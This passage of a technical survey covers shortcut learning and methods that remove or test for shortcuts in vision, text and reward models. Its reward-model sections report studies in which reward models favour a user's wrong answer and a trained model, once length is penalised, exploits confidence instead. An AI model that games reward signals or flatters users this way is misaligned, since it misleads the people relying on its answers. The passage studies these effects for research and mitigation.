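Le and colleagues tested more directly whether networks keep shortcuts in separate parts. They gave each unit, or neuron, in the last layer before the head a neuron spurious score, which measures how much of the unit's attention map falls on the spurious attribute. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image that contribute to an output. For unit i and N images, the score is

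s_i = (1/N) × the sum over images of [highlighted pixels that lie on the attribute / all highlighted pixels].

If a unit's map highlights 40 pixels of an image and 30 of them lie on a coloured patch, that image contributes 0.75 to the unit's score. A score near 1 means the unit responds almost entirely to the patch. Le and colleagues used 50 training images, each with a mask marking the attribute.

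In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units at the top of the range consistently focused on the patch, and those at the bottom on the lesion. Units in the middle switched between the two, depending on the image. The researchers then compared three ways of changing the network:

| Change | Worst-group accuracy | Average score of remaining units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.40 |
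| Switching off units with scores above 0.7 | 0.40 | – |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PruSC | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Switching off the high-scoring units barely weakened the shortcut. Accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 0.37 to 0.40 with a patch and from 0.57 to 0.59 without one, so a patch lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 20 before. Refitting the head afterwards on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 0.56, compared with 0.51 for a refit without switching off any units. The units with mid-range scores probably carry enough information about the patch to sustain the shortcut.

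Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits only the head on balanced data, worked much better, even though it barely changed the average score. It set 80% of the head's weights to zero, but the units it kept were just as focused on the patch as those it dropped. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0.46 to 0.82, while the average score fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. Le and colleagues conclude that the method changes how the head combines units but leaves the shortcut in the network.

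A score can stay the same even when the patch no longer affects the prediction. For example, if a patch raises two units by one each and the head gives them weights of 1 and −1, both units have high scores but their effects cancel out.

### Pruning connections throughout the network

PruSC, an earlier method by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, removes connections in all layers. It keeps the trained weights frozen and learns a mask that sets some of them to zero. On ISIC, it removed 65% of the weights in the head and 48% of those in the whole network. Its worst-group accuracy was only two points above that of Deep Feature Reweighting, but the average score fell by more than half. Two networks with similar worst-group accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their units still respond to the patch.

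To find out whether the network has a separate component for patches, Le and colleagues learned masks on training data with one group left out. The idea is that the mask drops connections that only the missing group needs. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 |
| Masked without benign images with patches | 93 | 93 | 49 | 45 |
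| Masked without benign images lacking patches | 18 | 99 | 87 | 62 |

The middle row shows that the mask removed most of the reliance on patches. A patch now lowers accuracy on malignant lesions by 4 points instead of 20, and no longer affects accuracy on benign ones. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch also fell, from 57% to 49%. Removing connections that handled only patches should not have affected these images. Le and colleagues conclude that the removed connections also carried information for recognising melanoma, which means the shortcut and the core features were entangled.

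Pruning could also have caused some of this drop by damaging the network in general. A mask of the same size, learned on all the groups, would help distinguish between these explanations. The class balance is an unlikely cause, because leaving out benign images makes malignant ones more common and should push the network towards diagnosing melanoma.

The last row shows the opposite case. Without unpatched benign images, the mask removed most of the network's ability to recognise a benign lesion by its appearance, but patched benign lesions still scored 99% because the patch alone was enough for the network to classify them as benign.

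### Vision transformers and the limits of the score

The same analysis found no clear set of shortcut units in a vision transformer. The average score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, and most units' maps spread over much of the image, so switching off a few high-scoring units is not an option. Deep Feature Reweighting still raised worst-group accuracy from 0.16 to 0.76 on ISIC and from 0.66 to 0.86 on Waterbirds. As with the ResNet-18, the average scores hardly changed.

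Le and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from all the tiles of an image. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much each tile draws on the others. In one ISIC image, four of the twelve heads in one layer focused on the coloured patch even when processing a tile that showed the lesion. This would mix the patch into the representation of the lesion, but one image is only an illustration. The researchers also had no equivalent of the masking experiment for transformers, so they could not test whether transformers have a separable patch component.

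Part of the difference could come from the score itself. Grad-CAM shows where a unit focuses, not what it detects. Le and colleagues describe a unit that seems to respond to the edge of a patch. Its map lies mostly outside the patch, so it gets a low score although it probably detects patches. Units with diffuse maps also get low scores, whatever they encode.

The attribute's size also affects how to interpret the score, because a map that highlighted pixels at random would have an expected score equal to the share of the image that the attribute covers. That share is small for a coloured patch in ISIC and large for the background in Waterbirds, so the same score means different things on the two datasets. The score cannot be used for an attribute such as brightness, which has no location.

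### Choosing which layer to edit

Anders and colleagues found that the best layer for an edit depended on the artefact. Simple artefacts with a fixed position, such as an image border, were easiest to remove near the input, and complex ones such as the mannequin head were easiest in later layers. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, choose the layer automatically. They need an image with the artefact and a cleaned copy of it:

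1. In each layer, divide the difference between the two predictions among the layer's features. The method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from one image to the other. The shares add up to the same total in every layer, so one can compare layers.
2. Weight the shares by how much an edit could affect them, and select the layer with the highest result.
3. Edit that layer so that its response to the image with the artefact matches its response to the cleaned copy.
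4. Repeat until the two predictions are close enough, or until overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

The edit in step 3 treats a layer as a table that maps an input k to an output Wk. It changes the weights to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where k* is the input that contains the artefact, C summarises the inputs that the layer usually receives, and Λ is the vector that brings the output for k* closest to the desired one. The output for any other input k changes by Λ × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k). If C is the identity matrix, this is zero for inputs at right angles to k*, so the edit leaves them alone. It therefore depends on a similar separation between the artefact and everything else as projective ClArC does.

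Yang and colleagues planted a pattern in one class of CIFAR-10 and one of ImageNet, and used the coloured patches in ISIC. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the affected class without and with the artefact. A method should make the two figures equal without lowering the first.

| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 94.4 / 100.0 | 81.3 / 91.7 | 61.5 / 87.5 |
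| Fine-tuning | 20 | 89.0 / 99.6 | 64.6 / 75.0 | 53.0 / 64.5 |
| Projective ClArC | 20 | 16.9 / 17.1 | 8.3 / 10.9 | – |
| Augmentive ClArC | 20 | 76.8 / 79.3 | 75.7 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 59.5 |
| Editing the final layer | 1 (ISIC: 10) | 96.7 / 98.9 | 81.3 / 87.5 | 60.0 / 64.5 |
| Editing selected layers | 1 (ISIC: 10) | 94.3 / 96.2 | 81.7 / 85.8 | 61.0 / 62.5 |

Projective ClArC almost closed the gap on CIFAR-10, but only because the network could hardly recognise the class any more. With 20 cleaned images, the fitted direction probably included features of the class itself. The comparison therefore puts both versions of ClArC at a disadvantage, since they can use far more images when labels for the artefact are available.

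Choosing the layer helped less than the edit itself. On ISIC, editing the final layer reduced the gap from 26 points to 4.5, and selecting layers reduced it further to 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 5.6 points to 2.2 with the final-layer edit and to 1.9 with layer selection.

The method needs few images, but someone has to remove the shortcut from each one convincingly. For ISIC, the researchers covered each patch with skin from another part of the photograph. Their ISIC results also appear to include only benign lesions, so they do not show whether a patch can still make the network miss a melanoma.

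## Shortcuts in language models

In text, a spurious attribute can be a single word, the topic, the writing style or the length of an answer. One can mask a coloured patch in an image because it covers certain pixels, but not a topic, which influences the choice of words throughout the text.

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang et al., 2025) gives an example from restaurant reviews. The training reviews that discuss food are mostly positive, such as one praising a pizza and another a lasagna. A classifier trained on them labels "The breading was soggy, and the meat was disappointingly dry" as positive. This review mentions neither pizza nor lasagna, so deleting those words from the training data would not have prevented this error.

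For example, suppose the classifier adds 2.0 to its score when a review is about food and subtracts 1.5 for these complaints. The total is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of "positive". Equally strong complaints about a hotel room would score −1.5, or 18%. Masking every food-related word would not help, because "soggy" and "dry" both describe the food and express the complaint.

### UNMASK: proposing and testing patterns

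Some shortcuts in text are simple enough for a line of code to detect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for these. Their main test uses the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, labelled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on this task. The search works as follows:

1. A large language model reads batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes recurring patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, and writes each one as code that returns true or false for any input.
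2. The pipeline merges duplicates, and a second language model checks that the code matches its description. Faulty code goes back for rewriting.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
4. A screening step looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A pattern passes if the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on these examples.
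5. GPT-4o makes small edits that remove the pattern but preserve the correct label, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the result. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

| Stage | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed patterns | 625 | 1,695 |
| After merging similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
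| With working code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging patterns that cover the same examples | 172 | 223 |
| Selected by the statistical stage | 10 | 10 |
| Verified on BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Verified on RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

The statistical stage returns a fixed number of patterns, so ten is not an estimate of how many shortcuts the data contain. Five of the MultiNLI patterns were:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal (points) | Verified on |
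|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Second sentence contains a negation | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

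The odds ratio measures how much the pattern raises the odds of the label in the data. The RoBERTa results support Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation, because three patterns that BERT uses changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points. The last row, which they cite as evidence, supports the claim less well. Removing that pattern changed the probability about as much as removing a negation did, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

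As a control, they ran the pipeline on film reviews, where it selected lists of words such as "bad" and "stupid". Those words are relevant to sentiment, so the causal test should not flag them. It flagged none of the patterns they could test, five on one dataset and eight on another.

The results on CivilComments, the collection of online comments, are harder to interpret. Six of the ten patterns contain words for religion, race or sexual orientation, which are plausible shortcuts for predicting toxicity. However, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot", which are good evidence that a comment is toxic. A person therefore still has to judge which verified patterns are faults. When patterns occur together, the edits also remove several at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any single one. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct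 label.

The code can also sort training examples into groups for methods that remove shortcuts. Refitting BERT's classifier head with these groups by Deep Feature Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%. The original work on Deep Feature Reweighting reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on single words that passed the same statistical tests gave 68.2%.

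The best removal method depended on the task. On MultiNLI, refitting the head did not help. It worked better to train the classifier alongside a simple model that can use only the spurious patterns, so that the classifier gains less from learning them. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on shared words, by 12.6 points to 65.0%.

### CURE: separating the topic from the content

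A line of code can count shared words, but it cannot reliably recognise a topic or a style. CURE handles topics by changing the representation x that a language model computes for a text. It first needs a topic, or "concept", for each training text, which GPT-4o supplies as a single word such as "plot" or "acting". Training then has three parts:

1. Train a classifier to predict the concept from x, then freeze it.
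2. Train a small network, the content extractor, to turn x into a version x′ from which the frozen classifier cannot tell the concept. A reversal network tries to reconstruct x from x′, which discourages the extractor from discarding everything else.
3. Train another small network, together with the sentiment classifier, to map x and x′ to similar vectors a and b. The sentiment classifier uses a.

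The extractor minimises

concept loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where the concept loss works like TABE's confusion loss and is lowest when every concept gets the same probability. The two terms conflict, because a perfect reconstruction of x would include the concept. As in adversarial training, the extractor may only hide the concept from one particular classifier, and this classifier never adapts.

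A margin M controls how much concept information remains. The penalty in the third part is

max(0, 1 − cos(a, b) − M),

where cos(a, b) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. If the similarity is 0.7, the penalty is 0.2 for M = 0.1 and zero for M = 0.3. A small margin therefore forces the two vectors closer together. A reversed version of the penalty pushes them apart and strengthens the shortcut, which Kocak and colleagues suggest using when the correlation will also hold in deployment.

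They tested CURE on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. They trained on reviews whose concepts were most informative about the label and tested on reviews whose concepts were least informative. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset and model | Standard training | CURE without the reversal network | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 81.67 | 80.83 | 84.00 |
| IMDB, MPNet | 79.33 | 79.83 | 81.50 |
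| IMDB, RoBERTa | 78.83 | 81.33 | 83.50 |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 89.75 | 91.50 | 92.00 |
| Yelp, MPNet | 89.00 | 90.25 | 90.75 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 89.25 | 79.75 | 91.50 |

CURE improved accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The reversal network made the most difference for RoBERTa on Yelp, where leaving it out lowered accuracy to almost 10 points below standard training. In another experiment, accuracy tended to fall as the margin M grew, but unevenly, so M gives only rough control.

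The test measures how well the classifier handles reviews about other concepts, but it does not directly measure whether a topic such as food still shifts the classifier's prediction for a negative review towards "positive". Comparing its predictions for matched complaints about food and about another topic would test that.

Kocak and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it needs no hand-labeled shortcuts, but it still depends on GPT-4o's concept labels. They had people rate ten of these labels from each dataset. The raters generally accepted the Yelp labels, while 70% of the ratings for IMDB were above the scale's midpoint.

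### Interpolated learning without a named shortcut

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, avoid naming the shortcut at all. Like Just Train Twice, their method, InterpoLL, uses the errors of a weak model to guess which examples conflict with the shortcut. It then mixes these examples into the others during training. For an example x that the weak model got right, it picks a random example x̄ with the same label that the weak model got wrong, and trains on

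(1 − λ) × representation of x + λ × representation of x̄,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5.

Suppose the word "male" is common in harmless comments and "female" is rare in them. Let the first number in a representation stand for harmless content and the second for the word, so a typical harmless comment, with "male", is (1, 1) and a conflicting one, with "female", is (1, −1). Mixing the two at the average λ of 0.25 gives (1, 0.5), which leaves the core feature unchanged and halves the shortcut without fully removing it. Mixing also requires some conflicting examples in each class.

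On CivilComments, InterpoLL raised a BERT model's accuracy on the minority group from 63.5% to 73.9%, while average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.7%. Group DRO, which had access to group labels, reached 69.5% on the minority group. Across three sentence-pair datasets, InterpoLL raised average accuracy on test sets that break the usual correlations from 50.7% to 67.1%, compared with 63.2% for Group DRO.

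### SHIFT: a person inspects the features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a harder case in which the training data contain no conflicting examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a linear head on the representations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

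Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders, as Ahsan and colleagues later did for images, but a person chooses which features to switch off:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much switching off each feature would change the classifier's loss, and list the features with large effects.
2. For each feature on the list, read the texts that activate it most and check which words it makes the language model more likely to predict.
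3. Switch off the features that are irrelevant to the profession.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still off.

The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features on the list irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column gives the classifier's accuracy when its predictions are compared with gender instead of profession, and 50% is ideal.

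| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 single units chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier did not return to relying on gender during the further training, even though gender still predicted every label in that data. With the gender features off, the profession was probably easier to learn. The researchers could not use the same procedure with ordinary units because they found almost none of them interpretable.

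Inspecting 67 features is manageable, but it first requires training autoencoders for many parts of the language model, each on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the representations. A shortcut could remain in this missed variation, which a person cannot inspect.

### Blocking directions during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes during training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as removing directions obtained from sparse autoencoders to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behaviour. Like projective ClArC, it projects out a direction, but doing this during training also affects what the model learns. The next layer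 receives an input with no component along that direction, so the gradient cannot change how the layer responds to it. The model therefore has no incentive to strengthen the concept in that direction, whereas RR-ClArC uses a penalty to discourage reliance on a direction. Projecting out the direction does not undo any use of it that the layer had already learned, and the model may still learn the same shortcut through another direction.

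Both methods need someone to decide which directions are unwanted. SHIFT reduces this work by listing only the features that affect a trained classifier. No such list exists before fine-tuning, so a person would have to either anticipate the shortcut or fine-tune once, inspect the result, and fine-tune again with the unwanted directions blocked. The second option takes about as much human judgement as SHIFT, plus an extra training run.

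### Length and other shortcuts in reward models

A language model can learn a shortcut from the reward model used to train it. A reward model scores answers, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. If people tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model then learns to write long answers.

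*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several earlier remedies, including preference data balanced by length and explicit penalties for long answers. Another, ODIN, splits the score into a part for quality and a part for length, then discards the length part. According to the paper, such methods generally address only one bias, which researchers must identify beforehand.

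Fein and colleagues tested five reward models with up to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct answer and a long correct answer. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, favoured long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

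To remove the bias, they computed a pattern-based direction from short to long correct answers and projected it out before the final score. In a test with 64 candidate answers per mathematics problem, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

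Confidence was harder to handle because it can carry useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred statement matched whether it could identify the correct answer. A higher correlation is better:

| Reward model | No removal | Half removal | Full removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
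| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |

Full removal helped the first model but damaged the second, which was already using confidence fairly well. Agreement with the user was harder still to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

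### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing one shortcut from a reward model can make another more important. Suppose a model rewards both length and a confident tone. Once length no longer pays, sounding confident may be the easiest way left to raise the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward

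original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model. With the penalty, answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and did worse on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The comparison shows that the penalty caused the change, though part of the effect may simply come from the model dropping expressions of doubt to shorten its answers.

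The problem is hard to detect because developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but training then leads the language model to produce different answers, including ones that exploit any remaining biases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes the answers worse. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing the answers a language model produces after optimisation, and tracking their confidence and agreement with the user as well as their length.

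### How large the tested models were

The experiments described above used models of very different sizes:

| Method | Largest model | Approximate parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Pythia-70M | 70 million |
| UNMASK | RoBERTa-base | 125 million |
| CURE | LLaMA3-1B | 1 billion |
| InterpoLL | T5-3B | 3 billion |
| Removing directions from reward models | Skywork and AllenAI models | 8 billion |

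*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected units in reward models to correct for five biases at once. It tests the effect on language models including Gemma-2-9b-it, which has 9 billion parameters.

Within this range, some gains persisted as models grew. Averaged over five difficult test sets, InterpoLL improved accuracy by 6.0 points for BERT-large and 6.5 points for T5-3B. The evidence for CURE at 1 billion parameters is limited. Accuracy rose from 70.67% to 73.83% on IMDB and from 93.25% to 93.50% on Yelp, but there was no comparison with other removal methods.

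These experiments do not establish that the methods would work on frontier models, the most capable systems available. Shortcuts can also differ between models. RoBERTa did not rely on some patterns that BERT used, and several newer reward models penalised the long answers that an older one rewarded. A correction designed for one model could therefore be unnecessary or harmful in another, so it is important to measure the shortcut again before trying to remove it.

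## Testing whether a shortcut is gone or only suppressed

A corrected model may still contain the shortcut in some form. Researchers can check whether the model still makes the errors the shortcut causes, whether the attribute the shortcut relies on is still readable from the model's representation, and whether an intervention can restore the old behaviour. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

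| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | How the model does on its weakest group | Whether the errors come from the shortcut or from hard images |
| Poisoned test set | How much inserting the artefact changes the predictions | How much of the change comes from having any unfamiliar object in the image |
| Attribution on the artefact | How much of a class score comes from the artefact's pixels | Whether that share changes the prediction |
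| Probe | Whether the representation contains the attribute | Whether the classifier head uses it |
| Restoration test | Whether amplifying the attribute's trace brings back shortcut errors | Whether a different intervention would do so |

### Poisoned test sets and attribution

Worst-group accuracy requires real conflicting examples. Where a dataset has none, researchers can build a poisoned test set by inserting the artefact into clean images, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues did this with skin-lesion images. To test for a text shortcut they had planted in one class, they printed the same text on every test image. To test for a natural shortcut, they cut band-aids out of other photographs and pasted them in. A pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion, so these results need the same caution as those with pasted patches.

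The researchers also measured what share of an attribution map fell on the artefact. For the planted text, this measure and the poisoned images sometimes disagreed. (The F1 score in the table combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct.)

| Network | Correction | Relevance on the text | F1, clean images | F1, poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
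| EfficientNet | none | 63.9% | 84.7% | 38.8% |
| EfficientNet | RRR | 24.6% | 83.3% | 65.8% |
| EfficientNet | Augmentive ClArC | 65.6% | 81.4% | 72.4% |
| VGG16 | none | 76.3% | 79.0% | 7.7% |
| VGG16 | RRR | 12.0% | 77.7% | 39.2% |

Augmentive ClArC gave the EfficientNet its best score on poisoned images without reducing the relevance of the text. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the method encourages a network to develop other strategies instead of penalising its use of the artefact. Another explanation may be that the text now raises all class scores about equally. The text would then still have high relevance, because an attribution map explains the score of one class, but it would not change the prediction, which depends on the differences between scores.

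In the VGG16, by contrast, RRR cut the relevance of the text by more than four fifths, yet inserting the text still halved the F1 score. RRR trains the network to be less sensitive to the masked artefact, so a low relevance score is close to the training objective itself. When the two measures disagree, the poisoned images are better evidence because they test the predictions directly.

### Choosing settings with group labels

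Most removal methods have settings, such as a penalty weight or a stopping point. As with Just Train Twice, choosing them by worst-group accuracy on validation data requires already knowing the shortcut. Suppose one saved version of a model has 97% average and 60% worst-group accuracy, and another has 93% and 85%. A researcher with group labels would choose the second and report 85% worst-group accuracy. That figure would overstate what the method can do about a shortcut nobody has identified, because a researcher who knew only the averages would choose the first version.

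Chance can also inflate the validation score. If the smallest group has 100 validation images and a model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the standard error is about 4 points. The highest score among 20 equally good models would average about 87%, assuming independent errors. A separate test set removes this inflation from the final figure, although a method with more settings to tune still has more chances to produce a good model.

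Selecting models by worst-group accuracy favors suppressing a shortcut as much as removing it, because the measure depends only on the model's outputs. Lu and Ji selected their models this way before checking what remained inside them.

### Why a probe needs a reference model

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen representations to predict an attribute. A linear probe predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the activations. A nearest-centre probe averages the representations for each value of the attribute, then assigns each image the value whose average is closest. A high score shows that the representations contain information about the attribute, but not that unlearning failed, because representations can contain information that the network was never trained to predict.

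Studies of class unlearning demonstrate this by comparing unlearned models with a model that never saw the class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, and Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, both removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then froze the representation and trained a linear probe on all ten classes. None of the unlearned models in the table recognised the forgotten class any more. The probe's accuracy on that class, in per cent, was:

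| Model | Gao and colleagues | Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 98.2 |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4 | 45.1 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 46.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | – |
| SalUn | 92.6 | – |
| SSD | – | 70.2 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | – | 74.7 |
| POUR-P | – | 83.4 |

The retrained model in the first column was never trained on the forgotten class, yet the probe identified 77.4% of that class's images. The features a network learns from other classes are often enough to distinguish a new one. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues' probe did better on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%).

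The two retrained models differ by 32 points, although both studies used the same dataset and type of network. The choice of forgotten class may explain part of this, since *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found that some classes are easier to recover than others. How the researchers trained the probe may also matter. Raw scores are therefore hard to compare across studies, but each can be compared with the score of the retrained model in the same study. In both studies, SCRUB left the class about as readable as retraining did. SalUn, SSD, Amnesiac unlearning and POUR-P left it much more readable.

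In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define the forgetting gap as the probe's accuracy on the unlearned model minus its accuracy on a retrained one. They found gaps of up to 15.4 points in systems where several organisations hold different parts of the same data and exchange representations.

Gao and colleagues also explain how a model can stop predicting a class that its representation still separates from the others. After unlearning, the head's weights for the forgotten class no longer point towards the average representation of that class. When the researchers applied random relabelling only to the head, leaving the representation unchanged, accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and stayed at 93.4% on the others.

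They then tied the head's weights to the class averages, so that unlearning had to change the representation. With SCRUB, this lowered the probe's score from 74.8% to 60.7%, well below the score for the retrained model. But the unlearned model then recognised 34% of the forgotten class, which it had not done before.

### Bringing a forgotten class back

Yong and colleagues tested recovery by fine-tuning each model on five images from the forgotten class. They counted how many passes through the data it took to reach 90% accuracy on new images of that class:

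| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Models treated with SSD and POUR-D, a relative of POUR-P, relearned the class faster than the retrained models and did better on the other classes afterwards, which is good evidence that some of the original learning remained. The SCRUB model's quick recovery is weak evidence because it no longer classified anything else correctly. The model treated with amnesiac unlearning never relearned the class, although the probe could identify it in 74.7% of cases. Probe accuracy on a class therefore does not reliably predict how easily the model relearns it.

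Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore a class without any training. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and applied 12 unlearning methods. With a sparse autoencoder, they found features specific to the forgotten class. They then changed each of these features in the unlearned model to

unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value),

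with α = 10. They passed the result through the model's remaining layers and measured how often it predicted the forgotten class correctly. Accuracy on forgotten bird images rose from 0% to 100% for random relabelling, and from 6% to 100% for SCRUB. It also rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer, for a model retrained from the pretrained network without any birds.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the retrained model inherited the features from pretraining. This is plausible, but the procedure also supplies information from the original model and amplifies it tenfold. Successful restoration therefore shows that the later layers can respond to the features, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model had kept them. Supplying the features is also not always enough, since EU-K, which resets some layers, stayed at 0%.

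### How the Association Restoration Test works

For a shortcut, the behaviour to restore is the influence of an attribute on the label. The Association Restoration Test (ART), which Lu and Ji published in July 2026, amplifies what is already in the corrected model's own representation. It needs a set of images with labels for both the class and the attribute:

1. Within one class, such as waterbirds, subtract the class average from each representation. Remove half of what remains along the line that separates the class averages, so that the next step mainly picks up the attribute.
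2. Average the results for each value of the attribute, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. This gives the class's direction u.
3. Check on separate images that the two attribute values are far enough apart along u. The difference between their averages must be more than half of their typical spread, and each group must have at least 20 images. Otherwise, leave the class unchanged.
4. For a test image with representation h and a true class with average μ, compute

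h′ = h + β × [u · (h − μ)] × u,

with β = 2, and pass h′ to the original head.

With β = 2, the image's distance from the class average along u triples. Suppose the first number in a representation stands for the bird and the second for the background, with −1 meaning land and 1 meaning water. If waterbirds appear equally often on both backgrounds, their average is (1, 0) and u is (0, 1). A waterbird on land then moves from (1, −1) to (1, −3). A positive score means "waterbird":

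| Head's weights | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | The head ignores the background |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | −0.2 | The shortcut error returns |
| (1, 1.2) | −0.2 | −2.6 | The prediction was already wrong |

All three heads receive the same representation, so a probe would give the same score for each. ART distinguishes the first two heads. Lu and Ji call the first case functional decoupling and the second a restorable shortcut.

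### What the audit found

Lu and Ji audited seven methods on ResNet-50 networks, using Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs, a dataset of small dogs, mostly indoors, and big dogs, mostly outdoors. Three were Group DRO, Just Train Twice and Deep Feature Reweighting. The other four were their adapted unlearning methods, which use a loss for how predictable the attribute is within each class:

- NegGrad+ uses this loss in place of its usual loss on the forget set.
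- SCRUB still keeps its copy close to the original model, but uses the new loss for the part that should change.
- SalUn uses the new loss to select which weights to update.
- SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the direction linking attribute and label.

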